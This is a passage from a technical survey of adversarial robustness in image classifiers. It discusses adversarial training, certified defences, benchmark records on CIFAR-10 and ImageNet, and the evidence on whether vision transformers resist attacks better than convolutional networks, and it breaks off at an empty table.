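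The score has two weaknesses for comparing architectures. Its ranking was nearly always right within groups of ResNet, ConvNeXt or Swin models, but agreement was between 78% and 91% within groups of plain vision transformers, whose gradients were fragmented along patch boundaries. The groups were small, most with two to five models. Even so, a score that treats patchy gradients as a sign of weakness could underrate a transformer, or the transformer part of a hybrid, because of how transformers divide the image. The score also relies entirely on the gradient, which masking defences distort.

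## Adversarial training and how far it has gone

Adversarial training fits a network to adversarial examples that an attack computes against it during training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on it. The method needs only gradients, so in principle it works on convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids alike, but settings that work for one type of network can fail badly on another.

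### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of ρ(θ),  ρ(θ) = 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

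S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example every δ that changes no value by more than 8/255. The inner maximisation attacks the network, and the outer minimisation trains it. If ρ(θ) is close to zero, hardly any allowed perturbation can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular known attacks.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. To test this approximation, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to find a much worse perturbation, though one could still exist. Danskin's theorem justifies the outer step, because it shows that the gradient of the loss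 at the worst perturbation can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for networks with ReLU units, but the training loss still fell steadily.

In one training step on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the training program draws a batch of images and shifts every pixel value at random by up to 8 levels. It then runs seven PGD steps of 2 levels each to raise the loss, holding the weights fixed. Using the perturbed images and their original labels, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and updates the weights to lower the loss. The program has to start the attack again the next time the same image comes up, because the network has changed.

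Adversarial training with seven attack steps needs eight forward and backward passes per weight update, seven for the attack and one for the update, where ordinary training needs one. Most later work uses ten attack steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that such an iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

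Robust classification also takes a larger network than ordinary classification. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but it has to bend much more to separate the boxes of radius ε around them. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although networks of the same size became accurate classifiers with ordinary training.

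Using a single large attack step would remove most of the extra computation in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained with FGSM at large ε fitted the narrow range of examples FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar failure on WideResNet-34. Training with one step from a random start gave 84.41% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack, while ten-step training gave 85.53% and 53.70%. The same one-step recipe did not collapse on the smaller PreActResNet-18. Clean accuracy did not reveal the failure, so anyone who applies a recipe that uses less computation to a new architecture has to test the trained model under attack.

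The collapse may be avoidable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a one-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs on a ResNet-18. Adding a guard prevented collapse in all four runs. The guarded networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and under a different strong attack they came within 0.1 points of networks trained with a multi-step method.

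### Empirical and certified robustness

Adversarial training yields empirical robustness, meaning the network withstands the attacks people have run on it. Certified robustness rests on a proof instead, as with the CIFAR-10 network whose upper and lower bounds nearly coincide.

Randomized smoothing gives proofs for networks too large to analyse directly. In the standard form, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the user makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

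R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap and the winning label keeps its majority. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. The proof uses only the network's answers, so it covers a hybrid as readily as a plain convolutional network.

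The guarantee takes a lot of computation because the user has to estimate p from many noisy copies, and relying on an estimate means the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. The network must also cope with heavy noise, which lowers its accuracy. The certificate fits the ℓ2 norm better than the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget. Huang and colleagues describe certified defences in general as often slow to run or weaker than adversarially trained networks against actual attacks.

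### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench lists the network from Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Six years later, the top entry reached 73.71%. The table shows the main steps, with the leaderboard's dates and the lowest known robust accuracy for each entry. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

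| Year | Network | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
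| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The increase from 44% to 53% in the table came with a new loss function, TRADES, which trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to give the perturbed image nearly the same output. A weight β sets how much the second aim counts.

Most of the later gain came from data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training overfits to them, so robustness on the test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. On the leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 from one 2020 paper reaches 57.14% without outside images and 65.87% with them. Since 2021, researchers have mostly used synthetic images instead, and the recent ones come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Image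 quality matters as well as quantity. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% with 100 million synthetic images from 2021, but 67.31% with 20 million images from a better generator in 2023.

Network size contributed less. Trained on the same 100 million images from 2021, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%, less than three points above the WideResNet-28-10, although it has about seven times as many parameters.

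### A scaling law and a ceiling near 90%

To find out whether more scale would finish the job, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula that language-model researchers had used for ordinary training:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither changes E. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on image quality, which they measured with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match.

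In the setting Bartoldson and colleagues studied, a training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. With fixed compute, a bigger network therefore means fewer images. With high-quality images, the best N grows as roughly the 0.48 power of compute and the best D as the 0.52 power, so a hundred times more compute should go to a network about 9 times larger and about 11 times more images. By this rule, the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 was too big for its data. Using the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. The 73.71% model used more compute.

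The same formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect synthetic images, because of the fitted E. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

They suspected that the missing 10% might come from the test rather than the networks. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people also classified the clean originals. The people scored 25 points lower on average on the attacked versions than on the originals. If they would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula.

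Bartoldson and colleagues called 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because fewer than two of the four judges named the original class and no person did so with high confidence. In 39% of these invalid images, the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A benchmark that scores these images against the original label counts a reasonable answer as an error. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

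The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula is based only on WideResNets and extrapolates over about nine orders of magnitude in compute. The human figure comes from three people, all on the research team, judging adversarial images computed against one model. It was also measured at a perturbation budget of 8/255 on images 32 pixels wide, where a small change can hide much of what makes an object recognisable. The study's firmer result is that the judges could still recognise the images in 1,902 of the 2,629 failures (72%), so most of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the model.

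### Results above the leaderboard

In April 2026, the best established CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench was still 73.71%, since MeanSparse's higher AutoAttack score had not held up under stronger attacks. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy, for ViT-L/2, a vision transformer with 302 million parameters and two-pixel-wide patches. The paper's more detailed table gives 74.94%. This appears to be the highest published result at this budget, but the model is not on the April leaderboard, so the figure has probably had less scrutiny than the 73.71%.

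Both record models trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, but Bartoldson and colleagues had 300 million distinct synthetic images, while Wu and colleagues had 50 million of slightly lower quality. Wu and colleagues report a speed of 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second, at which their run would have taken about 43 hours on their cluster of Google TPUs.

The transformer needed different training settings from the WideResNets. With SGD, the standard optimiser for WideResNets, the smaller ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy. With the Lion optimiser, it reached 94.35%, and 71.31% under AutoAttack. Lion made almost no difference to a WideResNet-28-10 (67.42% against 67.31%). The transformer also did best with a lower β and a larger share of synthetic images. Its robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were synthetic, but only 56.85%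 when it trained on real CIFAR-10 images alone. Earlier transformers had fallen short of WideResNets on CIFAR-10, at least partly because of their training. Testing whether attention itself helps requires matched comparisons, such as the one between the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S.

The newest addition to the recipe uses the diffusion model a second time. Huang and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the classifier's features for the attacked image towards a frozen diffusion model's internal features for the original image. The classifier runs alone after training, so the method adds no computation at inference. On a ViT-B/2 trained on 50 million synthetic images, it raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. The robust accuracy is below the record, but the network has only 85 million parameters.

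### ImageNet

On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy at 4/255 before 2024 was 59.6%, from a large Swin transformer. A ConvNeXt that starts with a small stack of convolutions was just behind. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues raised the figure to 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with ViT-g/14, a plain vision transformer with a billion parameters. They trained it for 5 billion image presentations on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, and tested it with AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

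Full-strength adversarial training at that scale would have taken about 20 times as much computation as Wang, Li and colleagues used. They saved most of that computation by training in two stages. The long first stage used small images and an attack of only one or two steps. Shrinking an image from 224 to 112 pixels a side cuts the number of tokens by three quarters, and most of the computation falls in proportion. The short second stage used full-size images and three-step PGD, and it raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 39.3% to 52.5%. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so they trained the network to match each image to a vector that a frozen text model computed from its caption, with the attack aimed at breaking the match.

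Their smaller runs separate the effect of network size from that of data. The figures below are for 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Each network also trained on the standard ImageNet set.

| Network | Additional images | Compute relative to the first row | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
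| ViT-H/14 | none | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, same schedule | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, longer schedule | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, longer schedule | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On the 1.3 million standard images, going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points and took more than three times the compute. On the roughly 13 million images of ImageNet-21K, the same change added 2.2 points. The larger network helped much only when it had enough data, much as on CIFAR-10. Wang, Li and colleagues found no sign that the gains were levelling off at the largest scale. The ViT-g/14 also reached 70.4% against ℓ2 perturbations, about 14 points above the previous best for a model trained only against ℓ∞.

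Later work has improved smaller networks. Huang and colleagues (2026) started from networks pretrained on a large image collection and added 4 million synthetic images along with the diffusion features. They reached 56.42% with a ConvNeXt-B and 55.53% with a ViT-B/16, both under 90 million parameters. The synthetic images accounted for most of the gain, adding about five points for the ConvNeXt-B, and the features added about two more.

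### The accuracy given up

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this drop in accuracy for all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed, comparing each first with the best undefended model for the dataset and then with an undefended model of the same or a closely related architecture.

| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Points below best undefended model | Points below matching architecture |
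|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, 5.85 points below the best undefended model's 99.50%. On 10,000 images, that means about 635 mistakes instead of 50. For the ten most robust ImageNet models, the gap is 13.06 points.

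The best undefended models often differ from the robust ones in size, design and training data, so a comparison with a matching architecture better isolates the effect of adversarial training. But many of Bunzel's matches are approximate. The stand-in for a WideResNet-70-16 is a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% clean accuracy. Even a WideResNet-28-10, which is much smaller than the 70-16, has 96.0%, so the bigger network's true loss is probably larger than the benchmark shows. The measured loss also depends on the choice of baseline. The robust WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 has 92.44% clean accuracy, a loss of 3.6 points from 96.0% but only 2.3 points from RobustBench's own undefended WideResNet-28-10, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

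Scale has narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between defended and undefended ImageNet models more than Bunzel's list shows. The most accurate model on the list labels 81.48% of clean images correctly, while the ViT-g/14 from Wang, Li and colleagues labels 83.9% correctly, about 7 points below the best undefended model at 91.0%.

### Whether robust networks classify as people do

Several findings have encouraged the idea that adversarial training brings a network closer to human vision. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, an attack on a robust network changed what people saw, producing convincing pictures of the wrong classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the idea on images built to make robust networks disagree in their classifications.

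One study used four robust ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained at 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier confidently gave the picture one label, such as "lion", and the other gave it a different label, such as "race car". This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

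People usually agreed with one another, and the majority view of the other nine judges predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images made so that two classifiers would disagree, each classifier predicted the person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

This result follows partly from the design. Every choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers, so the four classifiers' scores must average about 50%, but each classifier doesn't have to score near 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgments followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No classifier stood out in this way with the real participants.

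Results from 17 other robust classifiers are better evidence because those classifiers had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to people than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues also took into account how confident the people and the classifiers were, the two convolutional networks among the original four came closer to people than the two transformers did on images made so that other models would disagree. The researchers do not attribute this difference to architecture, because they had only one trained copy of each network and the training recipes differed.

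The min-max objective helps to explain the mismatch because it constrains a network's answers only within ε of the training images and has no direct influence on where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" falls further away. The results contradict the strong claim that a robust classifier draws category boundaries where people do. They do not test the weaker claim that adversarial training moves a network's boundaries closer to people's, because all the classifiers were robust. An earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, did compare robust networks with undefended ones, and people's judgments tended to agree with the robust network's.

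## Whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks

In 2021, several research groups reported that vision transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks. Others soon found no difference. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, sorted the early comparisons into these two camps and showed that the order of the networks can depend on how strong the attack is. Anyone who claims that transformers are more robust relies on three premises:

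1. Under the same attack and budget, transformers keep higher accuracy.
2. The comparison is fair, so differences in size, training data or training method do not explain the gap.
3. The gap comes from the architecture, which most people take to mean self-attention.

An engineer choosing between two finished networks only needs to know which is more accurate under attack, but one who wants to make a convolutional network more robust by adding attention needs all three premises to hold.

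### Undefended networks at very small budgets

The best evidence that transformers are more robust comes from networks without adversarial training. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked published ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 test images, using 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. Their perturbation budgets ranged from 0.001 to 0.01, where full brightness is 1, all smaller than the customary 4/255 (about 0.0157).

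Under PGD with a perturbation size of 0.001, ViT-S/16 kept 55.4% accuracy. Shao and colleagues write that convolutional networks kept at most 30.0%, but their results include two exceptions. ConvNeXt-S kept 42.4%, and SEResNet50, a residual network that also learns how much weight to give each channel, kept 35.4%. The figures below are percentages. DeiT is a vision transformer whose training recipe needs only the standard ImageNet images.

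| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | transformer | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 | 1.2 |
| DeiT-B/16 | transformer | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 |
| Swin-S | transformer with local windows | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
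| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| SEResNet50 | convolutional | 75.7 | 35.4 | 21.6 | 0.6 |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 |

Replacing PGD with AutoAttack widens the lead of ViT-S/16 over ResNet50-32x4d from 27 points to 35, but it also changes the order of the networks in between. Swin-S drops from 40.0% to 7.9%, below VGG16, a convolutional design from 2014. PGD overestimated the robustness of Swin-S by 32 points and that of ViT-S/16 by only 7, so a ranking based on PGD alone partly reflects how well PGD works on each network.

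Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, ran 20-step PGD on another set of published networks. At 0.3/255 the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images against ViT-B/16 and 86.3% against ResNet-50. Some comparisons reversed at 0.1/255, where the attack succeeded on 44.9% of images against a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% against ResNet-50. But these success rates include images that the network misclassified before the attack, which were 20.8% of images for the ViT-L/16 and 7.0% for ResNet-50. Among images that each network first classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 30% for the ViT-L/16 and 31% for ResNet-50, so this reversal comes almost entirely from clean errors.

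Two checks make it unlikely that transformers appear more robust simply because gradient attacks work badly on them. Shao and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps and found that the loss levelled off at a much lower value on ViT-S/16 than on ResNet-18, so the attack had converged rather than run out of steps. Benz and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted label to search for the nearest misclassified image. Over 100 images, it needed an ℓ2 distance of 3.98 for ViT-B and 1.74 for ResNet-50. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, found much closer adversarial examples for both models, at 0.468 and 0.371. The distance for ViT-B was still larger, but only by about a quarter, whereas under the Boundary Attack it was more than twice that for ResNet-50.

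Shao and colleagues also compared the networks with randomized smoothing, which doesn't depend on any attack. They placed a trained denoiser in front of each network and certified its predictions against ℓ2 perturbations. At a radius of 0.5, they could certify 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Part of this gap comes from differences in accuracy on noisy images, because a smoothed classifier can't certify an image that it gets wrong. After noisy images had passed through the denoiser, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of them correctly and ResNet-50 47.8%.

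### What a budget of 0.001 means

A budget of 0.001 allows an attacker to change each value by about a quarter of a level out of 255. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file rounds every value back to its original level, so the attack works only if the attacker can feed fractional values directly into the network. Researchers use budgets this small because undefended networks have almost no accuracy left to compare at larger budgets. Under AutoAttack at 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, no network that Shao and colleagues tested kept more than 0.8% accuracy. In the experiments by Benz and colleagues, PGD at 3/255 succeeded on at least 99.2% of images against every network, transformer or not.

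Kim and colleagues attacked DeiT-S and two ResNets with FGSM and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the attacked images, which expresses in decibels how closely an image matches the original. DeiT-S was more robust than the ResNets above 40 decibels, but the three networks were about equally vulnerable between 30 and 35 decibels. FGSM changes almost every value by the full budget, so 40 decibels corresponds to a change of about 2.5 levels, and 30 to 35 decibels to roughly 4.5 to 8 levels. DeiT-S therefore lost its advantage against FGSM at around the field's standard budgets.

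### What counts as a fair comparison

Early studies often compared a small convolutional network with a large transformer. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and ViT-B about 86 million, and that the two also differed in training data, training length and data augmentation. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The two networks reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

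Under AutoAttack with a perturbation radius of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%. The 4.3-point gap at 0.001 is much smaller than the 35 points between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d, and some of it may still come from differences in training. Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the AdamW optimiser and three strong forms of augmentation, because it overfits without them. They trained ResNet-50 with SGD and without those augmentations.

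Shao and colleagues found that robustness varied widely between models with the same architecture but different training. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% and DeiT-B/16, which has the same architecture, kept 20.4%. A third version, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, kept 59.8%. This method looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. The 39-point range across the three versions is wider than the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. Pre-training on more images does not explain the range, since the most robust version used only ImageNet. Shao and colleagues also found that convolutional networks pre-trained on 100 million or more images were no more robust than those trained on ImageNet alone.

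Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 architectures under similar settings and still found transformers more robust to adversarial attacks. Every network trained for at most 100 epochs with the same simple augmentation. Only the optimiser differed, with SGD for the convolutional networks and AdamW for the transformers, which fail to train with SGD. Tang and colleagues scored each network by the share of images on which it withstood all of several attacks. The ViT, DeiT and ViTAE families ranked highest. ViTAE is a transformer that borrows some properties of convolutional networks. Convolutional networks did better on natural corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C.

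The shared training recipe suited the convolutional networks better. ResNet-50 reached 76.3% clean accuracy and ViT-B/16 only 66.7%, so the transformer may have been robust only because it was undertrained. Tang and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, which raised its clean accuracy to 75.1% and lowered its worst-case score at 0.5/255 from 22.3% to 18.7%.

That fall is smaller than it looks, because the score must be a share of the images that the network first classified correctly. One adversarially trained ViT in the same study has a worst-case score of 75.8%, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 74.7%. As a share of all images, the undefended ViT-B/16 went from about 14.8% to 14.0%. WideResNet-101-2, a convolutional network, scored 9.6%, which is less than 9.6% of all images, so the transformer still leads under the better recipe at a budget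 of 0.5/255. At 2/255, the undefended ViT-B/16 scored 0.06%. The order of other pairs also changed between the two budgets. Under PGD, DeiT did better than ResNeXt, a convolutional network, at 0.5/255 and worse at 2/255.

Aligning the training has also drawn criticism. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) argue that cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation makes it underperform, so the results are of little use to someone who wants the best available model. They also reject parameter counts as a measure of size. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have just over 300 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as many operations per image and is more accurate. They therefore compared published networks, each trained with its own recipe, and found "no clear winner". Their comparison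 included ConvNeXt, which the 2021 comparisons lacked.

Pinto and colleagues measured accuracy on unusual photographs, how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, and how well it detects images from outside its classes. People often cite their result in arguments about adversarial attacks, which they did not test. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers find hard, ConvNeXt-XL reached 61.1%, Swin-L 59.5% and ViT-L/16 47.1%. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) makes a similar case for convolutional networks on images that differ from the training data. Neither study contradicts the results of Shao and colleagues or Benz and colleagues, which concern attacks.

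Researchers disagree about what makes a comparison fair partly because they are asking different questions. Those who train both networks the same way want to know what changes when only the architecture changes, while those who use each network's own recipe want to know which finished network is better. The first question may not have a single answer, because the effect of an architecture depends on the recipe held fixed, even among convolutional networks. When Tang and colleagues replaced SGD with AdamW, the robustness of ResNet and RegNetX fell in most tests, while the robustness of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, rose from 11.4% to 21.6% under PGD.

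### One activation function

Adversarial training lets researchers compare the two types at 4/255, where undefended networks have no accuracy left. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a transformer, against a one-step PGD attack at that budget. The setup that worked for ResNet-50 failed for DeiT-S, which ended with about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together had made the training images too hard. When Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

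Each network did badly when trained with the other's methods. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of accuracy under 100-step PGD when trained with ResNet-50's optimiser and without strong augmentation. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became very unstable with strong augmentation.

With each network on its own recipe, DeiT-S was ahead by about nine points under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues then changed one thing in ResNet-50, its activation function. An activation function is a simple function that a network applies to each internal value between layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, and transformers normally use GELU:

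ReLU(z) = max(0, z),  GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The results at 4/255 were:

| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

ReLU and GELU have similar graphs, but their slopes differ near zero. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. GELU's slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density, and it rises smoothly from 0.42 at z = −0.1 to 0.58 at z = 0.1.

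Adversarial training uses these slopes twice in each step, first to change the pixels and then to update the weights. In a ReLU network, changing the pixels switches some units on and others off, and each switch changes the gradient abruptly. The gradient used for the attack may then poorly predict the loss at the resulting image. A one-step attack cannot correct for this, so the network trains on weaker adversarial examples, and its weight updates also become more erratic. With GELU, the gradient changes gradually, so one step finds a stronger attack.

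Bai and colleagues take from earlier work the general explanation that ReLU's lack of smoothness weakens adversarial training, and their experiment does not isolate the mechanism. The experiment does show that the nine-point gap did not come from attention, because ResNet-50 with GELU still mixes information across the image only by convolution. They also traced a gap under visible-patch attacks to data augmentation.

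This result comes from one pair of networks trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training, and both scored far below networks trained with later recipes. A stronger attack during training might have changed how much GELU helped, but later comparisons with much better training also find a near-tie.

### Whether attention is the cause

Some of the small-budget lead of undefended transformers might come from attention. Swin and MLP-Mixer help test this because they break the usual pairing of attention and robustness. Swin uses attention, but Tang and colleagues found that its robustness resembled that of convolutional networks, and it was the weakest network under AutoAttack in Shao and colleagues' table. MLP-Mixer has neither attention nor ordinary convolutional filters. It cuts the image into patches as a ViT does and mixes them with small fully connected networks. Shao and colleagues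 measured its robust accuracy at 34.5% under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, higher than DeiT-S and every convolutional network they tested.

These results fit an explanation based on global mixing better than one based on attention. ViT, DeiT and MLP-Mixer can combine patches from across the image in every layer, while Swin, ConvNeXt and the ResNets work on local areas and shrink the image in stages. Tang and colleagues suggest that Swin's local windows and staged design explain its behaviour. The comparison is loose because the networks also differ in patch size, training data and training recipe. Shao and colleagues suggest another reason, that ViTs rely less on fine detail, and report that adding convolutional blocks to a ViT made it less robust.

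Benz and colleagues tried to isolate the effect in a toy experiment. They trained three networks, each with under 5 million parameters, to tell apart two images, one with a vertical black stripe on grey and one with a horizontal stripe. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 12.55 to fool the convolutional network, 25.06 for a fully connected network and 27.82 for a ViT. A convolutional network recognises a stripe wherever it appears, so the attacker could add faint stripes all over the picture. The fully connected network had learned only the stripe in the centre, so the perturbation concentrated there. Since the fully connected network had no attention and was nearly as robust as the ViT, the result suggests that sliding one filter across the image makes a network less robust, rather than that attention makes it more robust. The networks were trained on only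 two images, and Benz and colleagues themselves call the link vague.

Another argument for attention is that a network with access to the whole image should learn more meaningful features. Pinto and colleagues tested this by pasting a handwritten digit next to a photograph, with both indicating the correct label during training. At test time they randomised one half of each picture. Randomising the photograph left nearly every network close to 100% accurate, while randomising the digit cut all of them to about 50%, the level of guessing. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned to rely on the digit, the easier clue, and ignore the photograph. Only ViT-L/16 was a partial exception, dropping to 95.7% when the photograph was randomised.

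### Rankings after adversarial training

Several studies have compared adversarially trained transformers with convolutional networks given roughly comparable training. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer | Transformer's lead in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
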